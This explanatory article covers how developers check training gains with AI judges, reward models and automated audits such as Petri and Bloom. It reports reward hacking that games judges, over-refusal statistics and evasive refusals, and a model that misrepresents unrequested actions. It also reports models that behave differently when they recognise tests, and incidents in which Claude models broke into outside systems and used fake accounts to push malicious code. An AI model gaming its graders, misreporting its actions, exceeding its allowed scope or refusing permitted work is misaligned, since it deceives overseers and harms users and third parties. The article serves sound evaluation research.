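Pyatkin and colleagues then trained the same Tülu model on requirements that a program could verify. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2%, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. One task was to work out how a flower shop should set its prices, in a response with certain keywords, at least 972 words and some highlighted text. The trained policy kept repeating the keywords in bold and did not solve the problem.

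Here the judge's score revealed a fault that the program did not detect. GPT-4.1 also gave the policy lower ratings after training when it rated how well the answers dealt with the request itself, ignoring the added requirements. Adding a reward model to the training reward brought the AlpacaEval win rate back to 31.6% but lowered the IFEval score to 86.1%. Neither kind of score is a safe training target by itself, and each is more informative when training has used only the other.

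A popular benchmark also becomes less informative when developers train their models for it. IFEval has only 25 types of requirement, and many developers generate training data from the same list. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 58 new types for another benchmark, IFBench. Leading models of the time that scored above 80% on IFEval scored below 50% on IFBench. The new requirements may also be harder, so overfitting may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who sees a gain on IFEval should also test the model on requirements that were not in its training data.

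### From mathematics to writing, advice and values

Some of the tricks that the policies learned in mathematics could also be used in other tasks. For example, a policy can end an essay, as well as a proof, with a sentence claiming that the judge is convinced. The creative-writing policy that Liu and colleagues trained learned a similar trick, praising its own refusals.

How fast or how far reward hacking will go is much harder to predict in open-ended tasks. Kenton and colleagues expect that flattering or merely plausible arguments may be harder for a judge to detect where there is no objective answer, which would make reward hacking worse in writing or advice. But mathematics is demanding in another way, because a judge that notices a flaw in the reasoning still has to work out whether the final answer is correct, and may need to solve the whole problem. In writing, a reader can often see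 that a paragraph is repetitive without being able to write a better one.

An answer key also checks only part of what makes an answer good, even in mathematics, where a policy can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. In a commentary on their experiment, Kenton and colleagues give the example of code that passes its tests but is hard to maintain. In medical advice, a program might verify a dose, while HealthBench uses a model to grade the rest. Informed people disagree on questions of value, so there is no agreed set of wrong answers for calculating a false-positive rate, and a Matthews coefficient would measure agreement with whoever supplied the labels.

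Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful held-out judge in place of correct answers for tasks that have no checkable ones. Liu and colleagues did much the same with their gold model, but their policy still got high scores from it that it didn't deserve. In mathematics, the same exploit would have shown up as a drop in accuracy.

A developer training on open-ended requests could include a few hundred mathematics or factual questions among the prompts, have the training judge mark the responses without seeing the correct answers, and track how often it marks wrong answers as correct. If that rate rose, the developer would have good reason to inspect the other outputs. A steady rate would offer only limited reassurance, because a policy can learn to flatter the judge in essays without doing so in mathematics answers.

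## How are gains in safety and honesty checked automatically?

Developers also use AI feedback to train how a model behaves, such as whether it declines to help with a crime or admits a mistake. Behavior can rarely be checked against an answer key, so developers test the trained model by putting it in a situation and having a grader, usually another model, judge how it behaved.

### How Constitutional AI measured harmlessness

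In *Constitutional AI*, an influential early use of AI feedback, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels identifying harm. They worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Apart from some worked examples, the only human guidance about harm was a short list of written principles, called the constitution.

In the first stage, a model that tried to help with anything answered harmful prompts, criticised its answers in the light of a principle and rewrote them. The researchers fine-tuned a new model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, that model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt, and another language model estimated the probability that each was better. Each comparison used one of 16 principles, picked at random, such as choosing what a wise and polite person would say. The researchers fitted a reward model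 to 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then trained the policy to score higher on that reward model.

In one version, the feedback model reasoned before choosing, which pushed its probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses, so the researchers kept every label between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% label corresponds to a score difference of only 0.41 between the two responses, compared with 4.6 for a 99% label.

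In the main evaluation, crowdworkers held conversations in which two models answered every message, and chose the more helpful or the more harmless response. The researchers collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions of the models, and converted them into Elo scores, the scale used in chess. A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons. The policies trained with AI feedback scored clearly higher on harmlessness than a policy trained with human feedback on both helpfulness and harmlessness, without losing much helpfulness.

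Part of that lead may come from a change in the crowdworkers' instructions. When two responses were equally harmless, workers had to prefer the one that explained its objection over the one that dodged the question. The rival policy was trained on older human preference data from workers who received no such instruction and probably rewarded evasion, so it was judged by a different standard from the one it had learned.

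Bai and colleagues also measured harmfulness automatically. In earlier work, crowdworkers had tried to make an assistant say something harmful and rated their success from 0 to 4. The researchers fine-tuned a language model to predict this rating and applied it to 256 responses to each of 64 held-out prompts. For the policy trained with human feedback, the automatic harmfulness score kept improving during training, while the harmlessness Elo from crowdworkers' judgments declined in the later stages. The researchers suspect that the policy was becoming more evasive. A canned refusal scores well on a scale of harm, but raters who want an explanation mark it down.

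### Harmful requests and their harmless counterparts

The simplest automatic safety test is a fixed set of harmful requests. The policy answers each one, a classifier labels the answer as refusal or compliance, and the score is the share of requests the policy complied with. Leading models now do well on measures of this kind. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested models in simulated conversations and found that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 rarely cooperated with misuse. Earlier models much more often gave answers that could help someone make dangerous drugs or plan an attack.

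A policy that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests. Developers therefore add harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. The classifier does the same job, but here a refusal counts against the policy. This is called over-refusal. Suppose that a test has 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless counterparts:

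| Policy | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Harmless answered minus harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 5% | 65 points |
| Trained policy A | 5% | 7% | 88 points |
| Trained policy B | 1% | 45% | 54 points |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 0 points |

On harmful requests alone, the policy that refuses everything ranks first and policy A ranks third. Policy B beats A by 4 points, with a margin of error of 3.3, so the difference is barely distinguishable from chance. B's over-refusal rate is 38 points higher than A's, and that difference is clearly not due to chance.

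The difference in the last column is a useful summary, but it treats both kinds of failure as equally common and equally bad. Suppose that a million real requests include 1,000 harmful ones and 20,000 harmless ones that look suspicious. Policy A would answer 50 of the harmful requests and refuse 1,400 of the harmless ones, while policy B would answer 10 and refuse 9,000. Switching from A to B would add 190 unnecessary refusals for each harmful answer prevented. A developer might accept that trade-off for questions about biological weapons but not for questions about picking locks.

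An over-refusal test can also expose reward hacking. A refusal classifier would probably have flagged the self-praising refusals from Liu and colleagues' creative-writing policy at once, because it does not measure how persuasive a refusal is.

The classifier also makes mistakes. A response may open with an apology and then give the dangerous instructions, or it may discuss a sensitive subject at length while declining the harmful part. The assistants in *Constitutional AI* learned to respond in the second way, and a classifier that looks for stock refusal phrases could mistake this for compliance. It helps to grade separately whether the policy declined and whether the text would help someone do harm.

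Both tests miss some faults. When Bai and colleagues trained for too long, their policies became overly harsh or used the same comforting language in response to most harmful prompts, telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". These responses neither helped anyone do harm nor refused a harmless request.

### Sycophancy and honesty

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. To test for it, a developer asks the policy a question once neutrally and once with the user's opinion attached. The grader checks whether the policy changed its answer to match that opinion. Some users in the test should be right, because otherwise a policy that contradicts everyone will pass.

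Suppose that users suggest a wrong answer to 100 questions and the right answer to another 100. Before training, the policy agrees with 40 of the wrong users and 95 of the right ones. After training, it agrees with 10 and 60. It has mostly learned to disagree, since its agreement fell by 30 points with wrong users and by 35 points with right ones. It took the correct side 155 times before training and 150 times afterwards, so the policy got slightly worse overall, although the results for wrong users alone look like a large improvement.

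Many forms of flattery develop over a whole conversation and can't be checked against a single correct answer. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) released an automated tool for such cases and used it to compare 16 leading models on "delusional sycophancy" and other behaviours. One model simulates a user over several turns, and a judge rates how strongly the tested model showed the behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10.

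Honesty tests must separate lies from errors. A policy that gives a wrong date may not have learned the right one, and training that adds knowledge would raise its accuracy without making it more honest. One approach is to ask a question neutrally, then ask it again in a setting that gives the policy a reason to mislead, and count only cases where it contradicts its earlier answer. The questions should be ones the policy can answer, because a policy that always says "I don't know" never lies.

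Another approach checks the policy's statements against its own actions. If the policy deletes a file and then denies it, the grader can compare the denial with the log. *Petri 2.0* found this pattern most often in Grok 4, which took actions that nobody had requested and misrepresented them when questioned. Such a denial is stronger evidence of dishonesty than a factual mistake, because the conversation itself contains the record that contradicts the model.

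### Automated audits

In tools such as Petri and Bloom, one model probes another and a third grades the result. Anthropic developed these two partly because fixed tests become less useful when their questions leak into training data or when models become too capable for them.

Petri is meant for exploration. A researcher writes a short description of a situation, called a seed instruction. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates any tools that the tested model calls. It can rewind the conversation and try another approach. Judges score the finished transcript from 0 to 1 on qualities such as deception of the user, cooperation with misuse, and unprompted initiative.

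For its January 2026 results, Anthropic ran 181 seed instructions with each of two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, producing 362 transcripts for every tested model. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each scored all 362, giving 1,086 scores. Like Arena-Hard's verdicts, these scores are not independent, because six come from each seed instruction. Treating them as independent could make the margin of error too small by a factor of up to √6, or about 2.4.

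The absolute scores mean little because they depend on how many of the seed instructions give the model a chance to misbehave. To measure the effect of training, a developer should run the old and new policies on the same version of the tool.

Bloom is meant for measuring a behaviour that a researcher has already chosen. It works in four stages:

1. A model studies the description of the behaviour and any example transcripts.
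2. It invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
3. It acts out these scenarios with the tested model, simulating the user and the tools.
4. A judge scores each transcript, and a further model summarises the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. A fall from 20% to 12% after training would be within the margin of error with 100 conversations per policy, but not with 300. The cut-off can exaggerate a change. If every conversation scored 7 before training and 6 afterwards, the elicitation rate would drop from 100% to 0%.

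Gupta and colleagues tested whether Bloom could detect behaviour they knew was present. They gave models secret instructions to show ten different quirks and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine quirks. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. Spotting an instructed quirk is probably easier than measuring the subtler changes that training produces.

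They also scored 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, the highest of 11 judges, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. With so few transcripts, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.93. The researchers had refined the grading instructions by studying these Claude models' mistakes, which probably gave the two models an advantage over the other judges.

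The model that plays the user can matter as much as the judge. In one quirk, the tested model grew steadily more enthusiastic. With most models playing the user, the instructed and ordinary versions differed by about six points, but with GPT-5 they differed by one. A developer who used GPT-5 in that role could easily have concluded that the quirk was almost absent.

### When training and grading share principles

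Developers often train a policy on judgements based on a set of principles, then give the same principles to the model that grades the result. Some overlap is reasonable, since the principles are supposed to state what the developers want. But, as with a shared rubric, the grader cannot detect what the principles leave out. If it also comes from the training judge's model family, it may misinterpret them in the same way, as well as having the usual bias of judges related to the training data.

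The comforting phrases in *Constitutional AI* illustrate the risk. The reward model had evidently learned from AI judgements about harmlessness to score them highly, and a similar model with the same 16 principles might have done so too. The test of AI judgement had a related weakness, because Anthropic researchers wrote its 438 comparisons, some of them specifically to favour a harmless, helpful answer over an evasive one. High accuracy on this test shows that a model's judgements match the researchers' standards, but it doesn't show that those standards are right.

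In *Petri 2.0*, some of the tested models were related to the auditors and judges. The two strongest performers, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, came from the families that supplied the auditors and two of the three judges, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded its own transcripts. Favouritism may not have contributed to their success, since Gemini 3 Pro was also both a judge and a tested model and did not come out on top. To check, a developer could compare the two leaders using only Gemini's scores, because Gemini is related to neither.

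Developers disclose in system cards, the reports they publish about new models, that their own models take part in testing. Anthropic used auditing agents for the Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 system cards to study self-preservation and other behaviours. For the Sonnet 4.5 card, it also measured whether Claude models favour themselves when choosing between options, and found Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. Gupta and colleagues obtained the same ranking of four Claude models with Bloom. However, they gave Bloom example transcripts modelled on the system card's test, so their result shows that the test is repeatable more than it provides independent evidence.

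In the same experiment, Claude Sonnet 4's measured bias fell when it reasoned for longer. This was because it more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, not because it chose other options more evenly. Declining may be the right response, but a developer who needs a decision from the model would want to know that this was why the score fell.

Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 it transferred the tool's development to Meridian Labs, an independent nonprofit. Outsiders now control the code and scenarios, but a developer can still use its own models as auditor and judge. Training may also raise scores on a published test without improving the model's behaviour. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*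 that it is hard to tell from companies' alignment benchmarks whether training has simply taught the models to game them.

Developers can also search records of real activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes searches for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during tests and broken into outside systems. A first automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity, but its final stage still relied on Claude to recognise misconduct by Claude.

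### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it detects signs of a test than it does in ordinary use, so training can improve a safety score by making the model better at recognising tests.

Suppose that a policy misbehaves in 20% of the tests it treats as real and in 2% of those it recognises as tests. Before training, it recognises 10% of tests, so its overall misbehaviour rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2%, or 18.2%. After training, it recognises half of them, and the rate falls to 11% even though its behaviour in situations it treats as real has not changed.

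If researchers knew which tests the policy had recognised, they could compare its behaviour in the other tests and would find 20% both times. In practice, they usually count the cases where the model writes that it suspects a test, typically in its reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Petri 2.0* found that Gemini 3 Pro expressed this suspicion more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but much less often than recent Claude models.

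Anthropic tried two ways of making Petri's conversations more realistic. It rewrote the seed instructions to add concrete background and place temptations later and less conspicuously, and it added a classifier that checked each of the auditor's messages and triggered a rewrite if the message seemed implausible. On Claude models, the new instructions reduced voiced suspicion by a median of 21.7%, the classifier by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. If the two fixes had worked independently, the combined reduction would have been about 51%, so they apparently removed mostly different clues. These reductions are relative, so a 47% drop could take the rate from 40% to 21%, and models would still recognise many of the tests.

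More realistic tests revealed little hidden misconduct, and rates of misaligned behaviour stayed about the same for most models. Several models took less unprompted initiative, and when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had overlooked the subtler opportunities to misbehave. A lower score can therefore mean that the model noticed fewer opportunities, so developers should also count how often it noticed one.

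A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. In the four incidents Anthropic found, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 the task of retrieving protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%). In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

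Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because the models were better trained or because they recognized the test. Either could lower the rate of misconduct, so repeating the same test would not settle the disagreement.

### METR's review of a low-risk claim

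Developers also use behavioural tests in broader arguments that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company would very likely have noticed any severe, pervasive misalignment in its models. Its reasons include the company's experience with earlier models, how it trained the current ones, and its alignment assessment. The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which it lists as a limitation, and includes Claude's review of the argument. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" in February to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

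METR, an organisation that evaluates the dangers of advanced AI, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication, but METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and did not change its conclusions.

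METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

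METR's agreement is therefore weak evidence that training had made the models behave more safely, because a model with limited capabilities could do little catastrophic harm even if its training had failed. The same reasoning would be less reassuring about a more capable model, even if it scored the same on every behavioural test.

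## How is a reward model or judge chosen for the check?

Developers usually choose a reward model or judge by its accuracy on a public benchmark. Each benchmark prompt comes with two or more responses, one of which is known to be the best, and accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model ranks that response first. Measuring this takes little compute because it requires no training run. But most of these benchmarks are designed to identify reward models that are good to train on, and a model used for checking needs slightly different qualities.

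### What the benchmarks contain

*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are unreleased requests from chatbot users, so a reward model is less likely to have seen them. The researchers established the correct response differently in each domain. For example, a program verified whether responses followed precise instructions, while people checked every mathematics problem. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

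The average score can hide large differences between domains. In the 2025 results, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the company Skywork had the highest average, 84.1, compared with 79.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in mathematics Gemini scored 89.8 and Skywork's model only 77.6. A developer checking a mathematics policy should therefore look at the mathematics score. But scores for single domains are less precise because they are based on fewer prompts. The domain for precise instructions has only 160, so a score of 40% has a margin of error of almost 8 points.

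*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces another benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. One part has 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes on responses from 20 models. The other has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses to each, all from the same model. This second part is closer to a before-and-after check, where both responses come from versions of one policy. It is also hard, as the best reward model picked the right answer over a wrong one from the same model 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

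### Does accuracy predict the result of training?

*RewardBench 2* used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from an early 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked. The paper then used 17 of the reward models to train the same policy by PPO. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine standard tests.

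| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strong models from the policy's own lineage | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three weak models from the same lineage | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two models from the same lineage, trained on different prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

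The benchmark identified the weak reward models but could not rank the strong ones. Among the nine in the first row, benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points and PPO results by only 1.2, with a correlation of −0.26 that could easily be chance. The correlation with best-of-16 results was 0.71, but it drops to 0.35 without the lowest-scoring model. The PPO results come from the best checkpoint of each run, which the researchers picked using the test scores, so the table leaves out any later decline.

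The three Llama-based models had the highest benchmark scores and picked the best responses, yet they hardly improved the policy. The researchers attribute this to the difference in lineage between the reward models and the policy. They advise developers to use the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model on their own base model.

Frick and colleagues tested the same question with people as the final judges. They had nine reward models each choose preferred and rejected responses from 16 candidates for each of 8,000 prompts. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model's choices. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting policies and three models without this training. The best policy scored 38 points above the starting model, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes between the two. Four of the nine policies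 scored slightly below the starting model, including the one trained with the largest reward model, which had 340 billion parameters.

Accuracy on individual human votes predicted these results best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues used each reward model's score in its weaker categories instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the best of many measures tends to look better than it is. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results.

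Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, could test more combinations because they didn't use human votes. They trained ten reward models on the same preferences, with different shares of the labels reversed. Each model was the gold model in turn, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they trained a policy on the proxy and measured what fraction of the gain from training on the gold model it achieved. The proxy's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this fraction for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. But proxies with similar accuracy often produced quite different results.

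### Why equal accuracy can lead to unequal results

Accuracy would be enough if a reward model's errors were unrelated to quality, as in regressional Goodhart, and both were normally distributed. In that case, the equations that Wen and colleagues give simplify to

real share of the gain = sin²(π(a − ½)),

where a is accuracy on pairs of responses. A reward model with 70% accuracy would produce a gain that is 35% real. At 75% accuracy the real share would be 50%, and at 90% it would be 90%.

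Many pairs in their experiments did not fit this curve. With one gold model, the gold scores hardly fell as optimization increased. With another, the gold scores fell for nearly every proxy, although the proxies' accuracies were similar. Regressional Goodhart cannot explain such a fall, so these proxies must have made errors that depended on the kind of response. Such errors lower a proxy's accuracy, but the accuracy does not show whether a policy can exploit them.

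One warning sign is a judge that reaches correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. For example, a judge might correctly prefer the more sympathetic reply to an upset user but do so because it contains a bulleted list, in which case training would reward lists. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one point on three benchmarks. When a Qwen3-8B policy was trained with each, the reward rose in both runs, but the policy improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. Gemini 3 Pro compared the judges' explanations with reference explanations on one benchmark and found unsound reasons behind 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and 59% of RRM-32B's.

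This explanation is plausible, but comparing two judges provides only weak evidence for it. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations, which may be why it found fault with fewer than 6% of its own correct verdicts. The agreement figures did not reveal the difference, as was also the case for the judges that Liu and colleagues trained with and without imitated reasoning.

A reward model can also be accurate and still teach slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model places the responses that a policy is likely to write. For two responses y and y′ sampled from the policy, it equals

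½ · E[(r(y) − r(y′))²].

If a reward model gives a policy's outputs nearly the same score, the updates have little to reinforce, even if the ranking is perfect. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance in the scores, so reducing the variance to an eighth doubles the bound. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that suits one policy may be a poor choice for another.

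One experiment used a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and treated a separate reward model's scores as true quality. One training reward kept the true ranking but compressed the differences between scores, so it had 100% accuracy and a variance of only 0.111. Another had 66% accuracy on the policy's own responses and a variance of 0.630. True quality improved much more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward. After one pass through the prompts, the improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses, though the negative figure partly reflects the deliberately compressed reward. Accuracy still mattered in longer runs, where true quality levelled off sooner with an imperfect reward and sometimes fell.

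Newer benchmarks are meant to improve on plain accuracy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights each ranking error by the harm it would do in training. This weighting usually predicts training results better than plain accuracy does, though the correlation can still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores correlate more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks' scores do.

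### Training well and measuring well

All of these studies assess a reward model by the policy it produces, whereas a checking model is used to determine whether one set of responses is better than another. For example, the compressed reward that Razin and colleagues built was a poor choice for training, but it would give a perfectly accurate win rate, because a win rate depends only on which response scores higher.

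The Llama-based reward models may be a more realistic example, since they selected good responses but gave poor results when used to train the policy. However, they selected from responses that the policy wrote before PPO. If PPO failed because they inaccurately scored the new responses that the policy wrote during training, they would also be a poor check on the trained policy. The published results do not show whether this is why PPO failed.

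Frick and colleagues also measured how closely each reward model's ranking of the 20 Chatbot Arena models matched the human ranking. Ranking models is much closer to what a reward model does as a check than to what it does in training. How well a reward model matched the human ranking had almost no correlation with the results of training on it. With only nine reward models, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.66, but a developer has no good reason to assume that the reward model with the best training results will also be the best check.

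The advice on lineage may need to be reversed for a check. A reward model built from the policy's own base model is a sensible choice for training, but its bias towards text from that base and the risk of shared errors make it less suitable for a check.

### What a checking judge needs

A checking judge should be accurate on the trained policy's own outputs. Benchmarks mostly contain other models' responses, and none contains examples of the habits that a particular training run has just produced. Wen and colleagues provide some evidence against the need for on-policy outputs, since measuring accuracy only on responses from the model they were about to train did not consistently predict the results better. But those responses came from before training, and the aim was to predict how training would turn out. They also found that, for PPO, agreement between the proxy and gold model on highly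 ranked responses mattered more, and a trained policy mostly writes responses of that kind.

The direction of a judge's errors matters as well as their number. Suppose training has changed nothing, so the trained policy's response is better on exactly half of the prompts. If errors favour both sides equally, a judge gives a win rate of 50% whether its accuracy is 80% or 74%. But if the additional six percentage points of error all favour the trained policy, the win rate rises to 56%, which looks like a clear gain on 805 prompts. A developer should therefore report accuracy separately for prompts where the old policy's response is better and prompts where the new policy's response is better.

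The checking judge should also make different errors from the training judge. Benchmark scores cannot show whether it does, because two judges with 80% accuracy may fail on the same fifth of the prompts or on mostly different ones.

Finally, the judge should stay accurate as the models it scores change. Otherwise, a difference in score between this year's policy and last year's may partly reflect a change in the judge's accuracy.

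### How quickly does a judge go out of date?

Many developers fine-tune a small judge on examples of correct and incorrect verdicts because it is cheaper to run than a large general model. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how well such judges assess responses from newer models. They used olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers, and each test pair had one right and one wrong answer from the same model. The older models solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the newer ones solved 42% to 50%.

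The researchers fine-tuned three base models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, in three ways each. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, across the nine resulting combinations:

| Comparison | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judges trained on older models' responses, tested on newer instead of older ones | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| Retraining on newer responses, tested on newer ones | +0.3 to +7.6 |
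| Retraining on newer responses, tested on older ones | −3.3 to +2.1 |

A mismatch between training and test responses explains the drop in the first row better than the possibility that newer models' answers are harder to judge. Eight of the nine judges trained on newer responses were more accurate on newer responses than on older ones. Retraining removed much of the mismatch with little loss of accuracy on older responses, so a retrained judge can usually score both the old and the new policy.

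Training an existing judge further also helped. With DPO, the drop on newer responses shrank from 5.5 points to 2.9 for the Llama judge, from 1.6 to 0.4 for the smaller Mistral judge, and from 3.2 to 0.8 for the larger Mistral judge.

Judges lost more accuracy on new questions than on new models. Singh and colleagues found that judges were less accurate on unseen questions than on fresh responses to questions from their training data in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points. The largest judge usually lost the most accuracy. A developer who tests a judge on familiar questions can therefore overestimate its accuracy on the held-out prompts that matter for the check.

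These results are for fine-tuned judges on questions with known answers, and the patterns were broadly similar on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. The results do not show how quickly a large prompted judge goes out of date on essays or advice. The study also did not examine the risk that a refreshed judge will learn the training judge's errors, which will probably happen if the new examples come from the policy under test and the training judge labels them.

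### When a specialised metric is the better check

Researchers had built automatic metrics for some qualities long before reward models became common. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that work on reward models has largely ignored these metrics, and finds that fewer than 10% of citations in either field, reward models or metrics, are to the other.

He tested CometKiwi, a translation metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, on a reward-model benchmark where the task was to pick the translation that people had rated higher. The table gives its accuracy on the difficult examples alongside that of the two best language models from the original study:

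| Translation | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 71% | 62% | 59% |
| English to German | 61% | 69% | 68% |
| Chinese to English | 77% | 76% | 59% |
| English to Chinese | 80% | 79% | 86% |

The small metric was the best judge of translations into Chinese and nearly the best for German, but it was clearly worse for English. A developer training a policy to translate into Chinese could have used it as a cheaper and more accurate check than GPT-4o, but using it for English would have made the check worse.

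Gehrmann also tested whether models could tell if a summary's claims were supported by the source article. On 7,793 summaries with human labels, a dedicated metric did better than general language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those two agreed 89% of the time, while human raters agreed only 73% of the time. This suggests that the two models relied on similar features of the text, so using one to check a policy trained with the other would have added little.

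The metric had an advantage because it was trained on human labels from the same dataset, and it may have learned the raters' habits as well as what makes a summary accurate. Other studies have found that language model judges outperform dedicated metrics on similar tasks, and Gehrmann considers it an open question which is better. Because a factuality metric measures only factuality, a policy could also score well by copying sentences from the article, so a developer would still need another measure of whether the summary was useful.

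## When two scores disagree, how can gaming be told from a difference in standards?

A falling checking score does not prove that the policy has exploited the training judge. The checking judge may value different things, misjudge new kinds of answers, or have scored an unlucky sample. A developer can start with how the two scores moved during training, because each pattern has its own set of possible causes:

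| Training score | Checking score | Reward hacking | Different standards | Checking judge weak on new outputs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The policy exploits an error that both judges share | Both judges reward something the developers do not value | The checking judge overrates an unfamiliar style | The rise in the checking score is chance |
| Rises | Flat | The policy exploits an error that only the training judge makes | The policy improves at something only the training judge values | The checking judge cannot tell good answers from slightly better ones | The test is too small to detect a real gain |
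| Rises | Falls | The exploit makes the answers worse | The policy gains one quality at the expense of another | The checking judge marks down a harmless new style | The earlier peak was luck |
| Flat | Rises | Unlikely, since training does not reward errors that only the checking judge makes | The policy improves at something only the checking judge values | The checking judge overrates an unfamiliar style | The rise is chance |

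If the checking judge is wrong, quality may have improved in any of these cases, even when the checking score falls. Such errors become more likely late in training, because the responses are then closer in quality and harder to compare, as *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) points out.

### Changes in the gap matter more than its size

A strict judge gives lower scores than a lenient one before training has even begun, so the size of the gap says little about hacking. *SeekJudge* (2026) provides a clear example from agents that operate desktop software. The researchers trained policies against three reward models for 75 steps and also recorded how many tasks a rule-based program counted as complete. These are the changes in pass rate, in percentage points, averaged over three applications:

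| Reward model used in training | Rise according to the reward model | Rise according to the program | Unconfirmed rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
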